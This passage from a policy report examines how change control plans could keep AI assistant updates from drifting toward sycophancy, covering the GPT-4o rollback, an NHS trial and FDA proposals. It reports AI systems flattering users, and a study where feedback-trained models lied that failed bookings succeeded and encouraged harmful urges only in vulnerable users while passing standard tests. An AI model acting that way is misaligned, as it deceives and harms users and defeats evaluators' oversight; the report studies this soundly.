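This is the "catastrophic forgetting" that Hatherley and Sparrow warned about. Wu and colleagues used a simple retraining method, and a developer that mixed in some of the original images would probably have lost less performance. Still, a company that tested only at the new hospital would have recorded an improvement in all six cases. Testing against the original device, as the FDA advises, reveals the loss only if the test patients resemble the original ones.

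### Whether plans make devices safer

None of this evidence shows that devices with plans are safer or improve faster than devices without them. Dabek and colleagues write that low use of the plans "may represent a missed opportunity" to improve performance. This is a hypothesis, because the results Eglovitch describes are about how many devices have plans and what the public can read about them.

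The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices authorized through November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. If 60 in 950 devices are recalled, one would expect about one recalled device among the 15 that Carvalho lists with plans. Comparing recalls between devices with and without plans therefore could not have detected even a large difference at the time.

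A larger sample would still reveal little about how updates affect patients, because companies rarely measure patient outcomes. They have validated almost all authorized AI devices only on accuracy or other indirect measures, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), a synopsis of a journal article. When IMVARIA updated Fibresolve, it likewise measured how often the program was right, and its plan did not require it to find out whether fewer patients had needed a biopsy. Such a plan could allow an update that maintained accuracy but left patients worse off.

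### The UK trial on a language-model tool

Fibresolve answers one question about one group of diseases. Software that writes free text is closer to an assistant, and the FDA has little experience authorizing it. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list and reports that, as of September 2026, none uses generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) or runs on a large language model.

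British regulators have tried out a change control plan on an AI tool. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a program in which developers test regulatory ideas with the agency's advice. The agency made change control plans one of three topics for the second phase and chose the participants from 51 applicants, according to its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

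One participant, NHS England, which runs England's public health service, tested a tool called Safe Summarisation. The tool uses a language model to extract quotes from a patient's hospital notes and turn them into a summary, which a clinician accepts, edits or rewrites. NHS England's account appears in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The team that built the tool also ran the tests and interpreted the results, and the tests used only synthetic notes.

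Its plan allowed for replacing the language model, rewriting prompts, adding reference material and adjusting the monitoring. The team first replaced Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compared the two models on paper and flagged differences that might matter. For instance, the newer model refuses fewer requests, so it might extract passages about overdoses or self-harm that the older one had left out. The team then ran the new version on two weeks of notes, compared it with the old one, and had a language model grade the summaries.

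The test criteria required that no measure get significantly worse, and that completeness and "groundedness" (faithfulness to the notes) get significantly better. Completeness and conciseness improved, but readability fell and groundedness did not change significantly, so on a literal reading the new version failed. NHS England treated the result as evidence that monitoring can detect a change, but that people must then judge what it means. That is reasonable in a trial, but under an FDA plan the missed criteria would normally have stopped the release.

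The criteria were also poorly matched to the measures. When the team put the same set of notes through the system 500 times, groundedness stayed at its maximum of 1.0, so it probably had no room to improve. Completeness varied widely between runs, so one of the new version's two gains was on a very unstable measure. The team had also not calibrated the grading model. As an alternative, the team wrote 49 questions with clinicians. A language model answers each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and the system scores how closely the answers agree.

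The second test changed only the instructions. Instructions to write as a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, while instructions to write as an administrative assistant with no medical training made them more readable. A few sentences measurably changed the output, which supports treating a new system prompt as an update that needs testing.

Drift proved harder to detect. The team added an unfamiliar disease halfway through four weeks of notes, and none of the measures changed. The language model may have inferred what it needed from the rest of the note, so the summaries did not get worse. Or the summaries may have gotten worse and the grading model failed to detect it, because the disease was unfamiliar to that model too. Scores fell only when the team removed symptoms and other details from the notes, which left the model with less to summarize. Adding reference material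 brought the scores back to normal. NHS England concluded that watching for unusual inputs and collecting user feedback quickly would work better than relying on the grading model.

The team did not have time to test whether clinicians come to trust the summaries too much. A related project recorded how much clinicians edited the drafts. Fewer edits could mean that the summaries had improved, or that tired clinicians had stopped checking them. Return visits to an assistant are similarly ambiguous.

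NHS England also warned that small changes could add up to a tool very different from the one it had validated, and did not settle how a plan should track this. New UK rules on plans may not help, because they apply only to devices that an outside body reviews, and NHS England intends to self-certify the tool in the lowest risk class.

The UK's AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* says the trial demonstrated that plans and monitoring can work well together. However, NHS England itself calls the framework plausible but unproven in live conditions, and another Airlock participant's results support that caution. TORTUS AI, whose software writes up medical consultations, tested a filter for invented content. The filter cut the share of affected passages from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulation, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in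 real use.

The developer of Eye2Gene, a program that looks for inherited eye disease in retinal scans, proposed a change control plan that would allow updates as long as accuracy stayed between 70% and 98%. The program was 93% accurate, so an update could have lost 23 percentage points and still complied. Participants at an Airlock workshop judged the plan underdeveloped, particularly on how the developer would decide on changes. A second Eye2Gene model predicts which gene is responsible, but genetic tests are inconclusive in over 40% of cases. For those patients, the developer cannot tell whether the model is right, so it cannot use the model's errors to trigger a change. Advice to the woman who wants to resign is similarly hard to check, since there may never be a definite answer to compare it with.

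### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

The FDA has been taking outside advice on generative AI since November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met. Commissioner Robert Califf opened that meeting by emphasizing how hard generative AI devices are to regulate, according to Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee*. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered AI for mental health. Experts wanted the FDA to distinguish products people obtain directly from those a clinician prescribes and oversees, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From The Digital Health Advisory Committee On AI Considerations*. They also asked for a clearer line between medical devices and general wellness products. A general assistant that people consult about personal problems has no clinician overseeing it, and its developer would probably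 say it is neither a medical device nor a wellness product.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA is requesting views, not issuing guidance, and it leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

The paper sorts a device's functions by risk along two axes. The first is whether the software informs the user, directs the user toward an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts on its own. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be. A program that explains a medical term would score low on both, and one that adjusts insulin doses by itself would score high on both. Covington points out that the paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each level of risk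 requires, or how the scheme fits the FDA's three existing risk classes.

The scheme would also be awkward to apply to sycophancy. Flattering advice can be free of errors, and a rating based on the consequences of one output could miss harm that builds up over many conversations.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to reviewing devices before sale, modeled on how doctors qualify and are periodically reassessed. A company would first run the device on standard tests of knowledge and safe behavior. It would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, for example by running the device in the background without letting anyone act on its answers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers this essentially the testing that device makers already do. She thinks the FDA's paper skips the earlier question of how a company should specify what a generative device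 must do. Acceptance criteria depend on that specification.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Its quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again when the design changes, but a generative device's behavior may shift without any distinct design change. Monitoring could include repeating the standard tests, having clinicians review samples of the output and watching for a decline in performance. Lenz suggests that change control plans could help too. But she doubts that the agency will readily make this trade, because it has offered a similar one for other devices and, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The trade makes sense only if monitoring can catch a decline, and NHS England's measures showed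 no difference after a change that the team had made itself.

Many generative devices will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company develops and may change or withdraw. The device maker is responsible for the finished device but does not control these changes. Because of this problem, NHS England included loss of supplier support among the reasons for replacing a model. The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would let manufacturers detect and respond to changes in the model.

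It also suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about a foundation model with the agency, which device makers could cite with the developer's permission. Such a filing would not authorize the model for any use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. The filing would also do little about silent updates unless the developer agreed to keep it current. OpenAI and Anthropic do not face this problem with their own assistants because they control both the model and the product, but a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model does, as device makers do.

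The FDA is accepting comments until October 19, 2026. Covington notes that the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to guidance only years later, and expects a formal policy on generative AI could also take several months or years.

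## How updates come to favor engagement over user welfare

A change plan has to name a hazard before it can set limits on it. For the FDA's intensive care alarm, the hazard was that fewer false alarms could mean more missed emergencies. For an AI assistant, the hazard is that each update makes it a little more flattering, because the developer learns from users what they like, and users sometimes like flattery.

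### How users' approval shapes the next version

Suppose thousands of people ask an assistant whether to quit their jobs, and answers that tell them to trust their instinct get slightly more approval clicks than answers that ask about savings. Those clicks can affect the assistant's next version in two ways.

One way updates come to favor engagement is through training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company fine-tunes a model on example answers, then has it write responses to many prompts. It scores each response with several reward signals and trains the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts. If it adds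 one based on clicks, the model may become more agreeable with everyone, including people who never click.

The other way updates come to favor engagement is through the choice between versions. Before a release, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and compares their approval ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Because training involves chance, candidate versions can differ in how agreeable they are even if none was trained on clicks. A company that keeps choosing the version people return to most will therefore tend to choose agreeable ones.

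Users then rate the new version, and the cycle repeats. This process can produce flattery even if nobody in the company wants it or reads the conversations.

User approval does not explain all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 13 snapshots of openly available models, taken at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned toward a claim in the prompt. They rarely dropped their answers when the user objected, but every model with further training did drop them. This fits the explanation that feedback makes models sycophantic but does not prove it, because further training usually includes example answers as well as ratings. Model size may also matter, since an early study by Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers, according to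 *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two public explanations.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its second explanation, OpenAI says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The impact assessment in an FDA plan is meant to catch such interactions.

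Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

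None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its Model Spec discourages the behavior. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not made this work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease, and it chose to release the update.

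OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday, April 28, began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It published its first explanation on April 29, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and the second on May 2.

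OpenAI first said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Three days later it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give some updates to volunteers first, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These promises bind nobody outside the company. Its October 2026 announcements still did not compare how readily the old and new models agree with users.

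OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment. It does not disclose the weight given to the new signal, or the size or results of the A/B test, so an outsider cannot tell whether the clicks alone would have caused the flattery.

### Return visits and the version called HH

The New York Times reported on the same update in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) focuses more on return visits than OpenAI did.

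Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He said this was controversial in a company that had cared more about impressive research. The article reports, without naming a source, that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

The central claim comes from four unnamed employees, who said that engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested these on users. They said users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. An unnamed member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team thought HH seemed off. Three employees said the team set up a channel in the company's chat system to discuss the sycophancy.

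In its explanations, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the results it looks at in A/B tests, but not return visits. The accounts agree that good user numbers outweighed the testers' doubts, but differ on how much the testers had understood. If the unnamed employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the release and the company did not correct it. Both accounts could be literally true, since employees could have discussed the problem in a chat channel without flagging it in a formal review. Neither account suggests that anyone set out to make users worse off.

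The rollback did not end the flattery. OpenAI returned to a late-March version called GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, confirmed on the record that these emails alerted the company to new behavior.

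The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the stakes are, but they cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway or how much any one update contributed.

### Training models on simulated users

OpenAI's click signal was one of several changes in a single update, but researchers had already tested training a model mainly on user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the answers with especially good or bad ratings, then collected ratings on the new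 version.

In each conversation, the user talked about a personal problem, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice on a risky act such as trying a drug, or asked political questions. The researchers designed the ratings so that harmful answers could win approval. In the booking conversations, for example, the tool failed, but users could not see this and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned an error.

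Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The trained models encouraged people to act on urges toward drugs or violence, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

In a further test on the personal-problem conversations, the only simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement were those whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

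A paid rater is usually anonymous to the model, so training on paid ratings can favor only answers that please raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves, and an assistant with memory keeps some of it, so training on their ratings can make the model behave differently with different people. A plan that relies on averages could miss resulting harms, because an average over all users would barely change if 2% of them got dangerous advice.

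Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the trained models, but the tests missed much of the harmful behavior and often showed no change. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than it had before training. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking conversations the trained model then tried to talk users out of booking instead of lying about success.

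No real users took part, and the researchers admit that some of their settings were unrealistic, especially the one about risky acts. They also trained the models until the ratings stopped improving, whereas OpenAI combines user approval with other signals. The behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. So the experiment shows that training on user approval can lead a model to exploit a minority of users, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

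### How flattering answers affect people

Agreeable answers might please users without harming them, so showing harm requires separate evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the most direct evidence.

In one study, 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

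Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either an endorsing or a disapproving reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another not to.

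Participants who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 50% of those written after sycophantic answers contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 75% of those written after the other answers.

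The same people rated the sycophantic answers roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality across the experiments and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by ratings and return visits would have picked the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to make amends.

A warmer or more neutral tone did not change the effect on people's judgment, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person rather than an AI. So an update that removed the gushing language but kept the endorsements would probably still be harmful. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter. Yet Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair".

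The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral answer or group without advice, so they cannot show whether people would have been better off not asking. All participants lived in the United States. After one session, they reported what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologized or used the chatbot more.

### The case that engagement tracks usefulness

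OpenAI argues that people come back to a product because it helps them. If so, developers whose products flatter people will lose trust and then users, and the market will correct the problem by itself.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence for this position. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or what to forecast for the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

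The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. In tasks with a correct answer, they also made smaller errors. Both effects probably arose because even a biased adviser mentions some things people have overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

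People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although the evidence for this last difference is weak. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by a wider margin.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two experiments tested different ranges of sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people preferred a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial products to one that disapproved of people's actions. Conlon and Schwardmann started from a typical commercial level and increased it, and people liked the result a little less. Users may therefore like flattery up to roughly the level that companies already provide, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. If so, market pressure will discourage extreme flattery but leave in place the level of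 agreement that made people in the *Science* experiments less willing to apologize.

The topics also differed. People probably have less pride at stake in deciding how to invest money than in a quarrel with a friend, so they may accept correction about investing more easily.

The April 2025 update fits this reading. People in the A/B test had liked it, but users complained almost immediately after its release and OpenAI withdrew it within days, so flattery can reduce users' trust in a company. Complaints worked when the change was sudden and easy to mock, but the March version that replaced it remained the default despite Altman's criticism.

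Users may also misjudge how much an assistant has helped them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors less than the ordinary one but raised people's confidence in their answers more. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, have registered a trial in which participants rate an AI's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after learning which answer is right. If the ratings of agreeable wrong answers drop sharply after the reveal, clicks collected during a conversation are a poor guide to usefulness.

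Heavy use is not clear evidence of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This does not show that use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use it more. Either way, a rise in use could come from people who are doing badly.

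Competition can also push a company back toward a warmer product. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5, which validated users less, the default model, and some users complained that it was cold. That October, according to four employees with access to the company's chat system, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such targets give the people choosing between versions a reason to prefer one that flatters users, though they do not prove that the next update will.

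### Whether newer assistants flatter less

Sycophancy has risen between some model generations and fallen between others. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with users much less often than ChatGPT-3.5 had, and took neutral positions more often. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, found a mean sycophancy score of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. Gemini 2.5 was clearly but modestly worse than the other two, and the difference between 2.0 and 3.0 was not statistically significant.

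Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has trended slightly upward since 2024, but the trend is too weak to distinguish from chance.

Their comparison used only each model's first reply, so it may have missed sycophancy that appears later. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations of five exchanges, with a language model playing a user who insists, pleads or pushes back. Of the sycophantic failures identified, 94% came after the first reply. The most common failure was giving up a well-supported position when the user pressed without offering new evidence.

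In their September 2026 tests, sycophancy was still common in the newest models when users persisted. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26% of the 390 relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. The rate was roughly half or more for five of the eight models. The researchers wrote the scenarios to apply pressure and, where they could, kept those that another model had already failed, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They also don't show a trend, because older models did not take the same test.

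The developer's instructions made a large difference. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt that put accuracy first, the sycophancy rate fell to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the models also became colder. In a separate set of conversations, the share in which Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings or circumstances rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, brought Gemini's sycophancy down to 25% without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

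A developer can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy in an evening, without retraining, and could presumably increase it just as fast. How much flattery remains depends partly on how much warmth the developer chooses to give up for accuracy. The coldest version would score best on a test that measures only sycophancy, which is a problem for anyone choosing measures of welfare.

### Whether anyone has observed slow drift

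To show slow drift, someone would have to run the same test on successive versions of one assistant and find small losses that add up. To link the drift to engagement, they would also need to know how the developer trained and chose each version. None of the evidence above does this for an assistant in public use.

GPT-4o is the closest example of a gradual shift across updates. If Altman was right that "the last couple of" updates made the model more flattering, the flattery built up over at least two releases, and users protested after the second. But the evidence for this is a short social media post and reporters' interpretation of which versions he meant. The April change was also abrupt, and users noticed it within a weekend.

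The Gemini scores go up and then down, but they cover whole generations of models, so they cannot show whether behavior drifted a little with each update in between. The 54-model comparison mixes different companies' products. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that if the comparison's weak upward trend were real, typical models would take about ten years to reach the level of their deliberately sycophantic chatbot.

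In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model's behavior worsened round by round as it trained on feedback about its own latest version. That supports the mechanism, but the simulated users heavily rewarded harmful behavior, and the decline took only a few rounds. Real updates have weaker signals and other goals, so behavior could decline much more slowly or not at all.

The lack of observed drift is weak evidence against it, because outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Companies do not disclose which dated version of a model their chatbots are running, and researchers mostly test models through the API, without the memory or system prompt that ordinary users get. Developers could check for drift by running the same sycophancy test on all their stored versions. OpenAI's two explanations include no such scores for GPT-4o's earlier updates, so readers cannot tell whether sycophancy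 rose all at once in April 2025 or had already been rising over several updates.

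## Fixing the baseline and listing the permitted changes

Measuring drift requires a baseline version to compare against. A change plan for an AI assistant therefore has to begin by stating what the product is for, which version is the baseline, and which changes the developer may make without re-review. Device makers state the same things, but each is harder to define for an assistant.

### What an assistant is for

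The intended use of the FDA's intensive care alarm fits in one sentence, which is specific enough to show that predicting instability before it begins would be a new use. An AI assistant's intended use is harder to define, because the assistant may help the same person with a tax form, a poem and a chest pain in one afternoon. If its developer registered "helping people with whatever they ask" as the intended use, no update could ever fall outside it. A narrower use, such as drafting and research, would exclude much of what people already do with the product.

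One possible substitute is a behavior specification, in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks instructions by authority. Users cannot override the "root" rules, which mostly prohibit serious harms, but they can change defaults such as tone. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has fewer fixed rules and explains at greater length how Claude should weigh competing considerations.

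Both companies address engagement. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in October 2025 the company added a root-level section to the Model Spec discouraging language likely to make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. A reviewer could use either company's guidance to argue that an assistant should not cheer on an angry resignation.

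However, a specification has several weaknesses as a boundary for updates. It describes an aim, whereas a device's intended use is tied to a product the FDA has examined. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and admits that its models do not yet fully match it. An update could bring an assistant closer to the Model Spec on most points while making it more sycophantic. OpenAI also stresses that the Model Spec covers only the model, not the whole product, which includes memory, monitoring and other layers. Abraham and Bucknall pointed out that many changes happen in those layers.

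The developer can also rewrite the Model Spec. OpenAI's notes record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. A revision on October 29, 2026 reorganized the document around five values, including honesty, care and respect for human agency. It also changed some default behavior and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such announcements. OpenAI had said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not publish a blog post for every revision. If a plan referred only to "the Model Spec", the developer could change what the plan permits by editing that document. The plan would have to cite a dated version and treat any revision as a change to the plan itself, which the FDA would normally expect to review.

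Anthropic's document is harder to test against. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and acknowledges that this gives up some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also to consider their long-term wellbeing. Two reviewers could read the same answer to the woman who wants to resign and disagree about whether it balances the two correctly. But Anthropic also writes that clear rules make the most sense where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. Encouragement to stop taking prescribed medication is a good candidate for such a rule.

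Alternatively, the plan could list high-stakes uses, such as questions about medical symptoms, self-harm, debt, or leaving a job or partner. This comes closest to a device's intended use, because a reviewer can write test conversations for each entry. Developers can already detect some of these situations automatically. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began routing conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models it considered better at handling them. But users do not say what they are using an assistant for, and a question about a recipe can turn into one about not eating. The list would also miss harm in everyday matters. Cheng and colleagues found, for example, that sycophantic answers made people in personal conflicts less willing to apologize.

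A list of forbidden behavioral shifts would apply whatever the topic. It might forbid the developer to release a version that, more often than the baseline, endorses harmful plans, discourages people from consulting friends, or ends its answers with hooks that prolong the conversation. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in GPT-5.3 Instant. Under such a list, OpenAI would have had to count these phrases in each version before release.

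A list of forbidden shifts addresses the trade of welfare for engagement most directly, and it does not require anyone to define what an assistant is for. However, its drafters can only forbid shifts they have thought of. They can reduce this problem by using the other two documents. High-stakes uses can guide the choice of test conversations, and a dated specification can help decide which answers are wrong, but the list of shifts would still set the boundary.

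### Which version counts as the baseline

The baseline has to be a complete configuration of the product, because the same weights can behave very differently under another system prompt. The developer should record the weights, system prompt, memory settings, routing rules, safety filters, tools and computing limits together, and keep a copy that still runs.

Keeping a copy matters because developers withdraw old versions quickly. When OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. But a developer can evidently withdraw a model from users and still keep it running for tests. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and left access through its programming interface unchanged.

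One product may need several baselines. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to make its language less flattering for users on the Free and Go plans and those not signed in, according to Releasebot. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, and those subscribers got the change only in the model that ChatGPT can switch to after they reach their message limit. The main Plus and Pro model may already have been less flattering, but a single baseline for "ChatGPT" would hide any such difference.

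The developer also has to freeze the scoring rules. OpenAI publishes scores for how well its successive models comply with the Model Spec. It believes the improvement across models is real, but notes that a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer policies. If the rules change along with the product, a rising score may mean only that the company has brought its rules closer to what its newest model does.

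Finally, the baseline itself has to be acceptable. Suppose OpenAI had registered the late-March 2025 version of GPT-4o, apparently one of the versions Sam Altman called too sycophantic. A plan that only prohibited further decline would have allowed that level of flattery to continue. The FDA avoids this problem by requiring a device to be safe and effective before any planned change, and an assistant's first review would need a similar minimum standard.

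### Sorting updates by kind

Once the baseline is fixed, the plan has to say which changes from it need outside review. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, proposed that scrutiny should depend on the kind of update. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* explains how the nonprofit examined 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models. Systemic risk here comes from a model's wide reach and from the many services that depend on it.

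By this method, 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment, while only 4.8% mainly improved safety or security. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 143 changelogs, so the Future Society probably counted something else, such as the individual changes they list. The figures also describe potential risk, judged by type of update, not observed harm. The organization also found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases.

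The Future Society wants comprehensive risk assessments for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to a new platform. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools could get a simplified assessment or none, and it wants regulators to encourage safety improvements. It compares this approach with the European code's idea that developers need not start the assessment from scratch if they neither increase a model's capabilities nor weaken its safety features.

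The principle is sound, but these categories do not suit sycophancy, because flattery is not a new capability. Google's release of its Gemini app for iPhones would need a comprehensive assessment, though it may not have changed any answers. The April 2025 GPT-4o update might have counted as a minor improvement, since it combined adjustments that each looked beneficial. The essay uses that update as a warning and concedes that defining and measuring changes correctly is the hard part. A plan to protect user welfare therefore has to sort updates differently.

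### A sample list in three classes

Two considerations matter most here. One is whether the tests fixed at the baseline can still measure a change's effects. The other is whether the change gives the model a new reason to please users. On that basis, a sample list might look like this:

| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version that passed every test | Free | The developer already has the results |
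| Urgent safety fix that only blocks a dangerous type of answer | Free | Waiting could do more harm; tests follow within two weeks |
| Safety fix made by retraining | Permitted if tests are passed | Retraining can alter other behavior |
| New system prompt | Permitted if tests are passed | A few sentences can change how often the assistant agrees |
| Retraining on newer data with the same reward signals | Permitted if tests are passed | The purpose of training stays the same |
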